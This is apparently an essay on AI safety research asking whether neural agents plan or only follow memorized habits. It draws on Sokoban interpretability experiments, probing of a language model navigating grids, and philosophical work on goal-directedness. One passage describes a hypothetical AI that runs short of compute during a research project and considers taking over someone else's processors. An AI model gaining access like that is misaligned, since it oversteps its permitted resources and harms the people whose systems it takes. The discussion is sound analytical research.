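5. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

In one level, a path growing back from the target passed a junction, continued straight up, turned a corner and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back towards the junction, and the other branch grew until it joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack, and its plan went straight through the wall.

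This is close to a blocked-path test inside the network. If the network had recalled a detour for this layout, it would not have needed to build the failing path first and then withdraw it. The level was also 20 by 20 squares, four times the area of any training level.

Other results suggest that the mechanism matters in ordinary play. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store parts of the plan. Clearing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also cleared a random 37 of the plan channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. They also found the weights that extend paths, and the competition between paths, in four other separately trained networks.

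Researchers have disagreed over whether to call this process search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not compare several plans and pick the best. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the benefit of extra time did not track how much work A* needed. The 2025 study weakens that conclusion because it shows two rival paths active at once, with one suppressing the other. A path's strength is still a crude evaluation. Whatever we call the process, the route depends on where the walls, boxes and targets are now, which is enough for goal-directed rerouting.

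The Sokoban results are less informative about where the alternatives come from. The network trained on 900,000 levels full of walls, so it had plenty of practice at finding a way round them. Walls that appear in the middle of a level were new, but the network processes the whole board again at every step and could apply the same procedure. The game also suits a network whose internal layout matches the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

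### What decoding shows without intervention

A probe can find information that the network hardly uses. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to predict where boxes would go and another to predict the agent's path. They scored both with F1, a measure that penalizes missed cases and false alarms. The box probe scored 86.4%, and edits based on it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent probe scored 72.3%, but edits based on it worked in only 7.1% of cases.

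Taufeeque and colleagues later explained that the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Under a more lenient count that accepted any alternative direction, edits based on the agent probe had worked in 20.7% of cases, while editing the agent's path channels directly worked in 53.2%. Similarly, the taxi classifier identified the taxi's position well but was a poor guide to editing it.

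This matters for Arghal and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated grids about equally well when they were rotated or reflected. The researchers decoded a coarse map from the model's activity. A small network with one hidden layer identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. It often missed walls, which a planner would need to know about. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a simpler linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares correctly, compared with 75.7% for the small network.

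Arghal and colleagues then tried to decode the model's next ten moves. After the model reasoned, their best decoder predicted the next move correctly in 66.5% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. From the activity before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% (0.25⁵) for guessing. Larger decoders did not consistently do better, which makes it less likely that the decoder was working out the route itself. The activity contained some information about later moves, but much less than the Sokoban network's activity did.

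The model's moves also fit the decoded map less well than the real grid. On average, about 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they had to pick one square each for the agent and the goal when the decoded positions were blurred.

In preliminary experiments, they replaced some of the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. This confirms that the model's moves depend on information about the grid, but not that the model uses the map the researchers decoded. Their evidence for planning is therefore weaker than the Sokoban evidence, although their agent is more like the agents people use.

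The model sometimes fetched a key even when there was no door to open, which suggests a habit from training, but it still reached the goal in 98.9% of all runs without a door. When two routes were equally short, it reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with a key on one of them and 75.5% of runs without a key, a difference that could be chance with 100 pairs of runs. Whether such a habit counts against saying that the agent has a goal depends on what we mean by having one.

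### From memorized plans to planning on the spot

In a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott discuss how much planning a capable AI needs. Gillen describes a spectrum from programs that repeat a fixed sequence of actions to programs that choose every action by working backwards from the outcome they are meant to produce. Programs in between have memorized increasingly abstract patterns, which let them handle situations that resemble their training only in a general way.

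Gillen does not count a memorized detour as evidence of planning, but an agent that uses one may still be able to plan. Storing plans that worked before is useful to any agent, though those plans help less when an obstacle is new. Gillen therefore wants to see an agent overcome a variety of new obstacles, and to know enough about its history to be sure it is not repeating earlier actions.

MacDermott doubts that more capable systems necessarily plan more internally. They may instead have memorized more useful evaluations and habits that together let them pursue a goal competently. The same system might look ahead when it plays chess but tell jokes by repeating memorized ones. On this view, a memorized detour is little evidence that a system lacks a goal, because goal-directed behaviour may consist largely of such habits.

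Part of this disagreement is about words. If memorized habits combine to get an agent around many unrelated new obstacles, Gillen would call the combination a planning algorithm. The substantive disagreement is about how far this ability extends. Suppose an AI can carry out a new six-month research project and runs short of computing power. Gillen expects it to consider gaining access to someone else's processors, because parts of the research would be less like its training than that step would be. MacDermott thinks it might know how to gain access but never consider it, because its planning covers only research tactics. A system may have knowledge that it can use in only some contexts. For example, some language models could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son when given her name.

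To settle this, an experimenter would have to block the agent's usual means in several unrelated settings and compare the results. Getting around a new obstacle in a maze would not be enough, because both researchers could accept that the agent plans in mazes. Gillen also said, when OpenAI's o1 was recent, that language models mostly could not plan around entirely new obstacles. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 make that doubtful now, although developers may have trained their models on similar games.

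### Clean and messy goals

A goal need not be a separate part of an agent. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Joe Carlsmith describes a clean agent as having a goal in one place and a general ability to pursue goals in another, so replacing the goal would redirect the same ability. In a messy agent, the pursuit of a goal emerges from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires, and the goal is hard to separate from the skills. Carlsmith calls behaviour "sphex-ish", after a wasp known for its rigid routines, if it stops serving its apparent goal when circumstances change a little. This is a matter of degree, and Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle.

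Local habits can be the better choice for an agent with limited time. Carlsmith's example is a bond trader whose learned instincts work better than reasoning explicitly about every trade, but would misfire in another market. Similarly, suppose planning a route takes an agent 1 minute and always works, while a stored detour takes no thought but wastes 10 minutes whenever it leads to a dead end. The stored detour is faster on average if it fails less than 10% of the time. If it fails in 2% of familiar buildings and 40% of unfamiliar ones, it wastes an average of 0.2 minutes in familiar buildings but 4 minutes in unfamiliar ones, where planning is better.

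On Carlsmith's account, a memorized detour does not count against a goal, but it suggests that the agent's pursuit of the goal is less robust. The cost calculation explains why training would favour the habit, but not whether the agent uses the habit for the sake of the goal. That should become clearer once the detour stops working. An agent that pursues the goal, however messily, should have some other process that overrides the habit, as a driver gives up a favourite back road after finding it flooded. If nothing in the agent ever overrides the habit, the agent has it only because training favoured it, and does not use it for the sake of the goal.

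Even the Sokoban network is not a perfect example of goal-directed planning. Its training penalized every step, but the values in its path channels do not record how long a route is. The network usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. Its tendency to take short routes is thus part of how it plans rather than a separately stored goal.

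The term "messy goals" is also broad enough to fit almost any successful policy. Carlsmith acknowledges the distinction is not fully clear and warns that talk of goals may be misguided for some networks. A policy can earn high reward in training without pursuing anything coherent outside it. Calling its goal messy would then explain nothing, unless the label helps predict what the policy does when its habits fail.

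### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we may attribute goals to a system, whatever happens inside it, when doing so helps us explain and predict its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a measure that MacDermott and others based on this idea. Under this measure, an agent is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to bring that outcome about. In a maze, a mouse that wanders at random gets the lowest score for wanting the cheese, and one that always makes the single best move gets the highest.

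On this view, a memorized detour is evidence against an agent having a goal only if it makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict from that goal. It doesn't in familiar mazes where the stored detour is always the best route, so the agent gets the same score there as a planner and counts as equally goal-directed.

But the score depends on which situations we include. Suppose 95 of 100 test mazes resemble training, and in the other five the familiar detour visibly leads to a dead end. If an agent follows only its habit, predictions based on a goal will be right in the 95 familiar mazes and wrong in the other five. This doesn't matter to someone who needs to predict the agent only in familiar mazes, but someone who wants to know what it will do at a new obstacle has to run the same tests as a researcher who cares about the agent's inner workings. So memorized detours and rerouting are not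 equivalent, even if we care only about prediction and set aside the question of mechanism.

### Doubts about measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internal activity gives an objective measure of goal-directedness. One problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can always add conditions. Another is that the result depends on the observer's model of the situation. If every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that moves at random reaches it just as well as one that heads for it. They conclude that a measurement reflects how well a particular model fits the agent, rather than a property of the agent itself.

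They also doubt that we can find goals inside networks, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then tried to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect every goal to leave the same trace in the weights, but it is weak evidence against the Sokoban findings. The Sokoban researchers studied the activity of individual networks that act over many steps, and tested their findings by editing that activity.

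Rajcic and Søgaard argue that successful rerouting cannot objectively establish that an agent has a goal, nor can a memorized detour objectively count against it. They cite biological research suggesting that animals can learn to move through structured tasks without representing a specific goal. An agent could likewise learn which step usually comes next and still behave in a goal-directed way. They would rather study how such behaviour emerges in simulations, including multi-agent ones, than look for a goal inside a single agent.

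Their point about fine descriptions is hard to answer when we ask exactly what an agent wants. In the maze, the target could be the goal square, its colour, or the end of the episode, and the CoinRun experiments show that such differences matter. But here the agent reaches all three at the same place, and entering a corridor whose far end is visibly closed serves none of them. If the agent repeatedly enters it anyway, and other tests show that it can see the closure, we have good evidence that the detour is a habit, even if we cannot say which of the three targets the agent would otherwise pursue.
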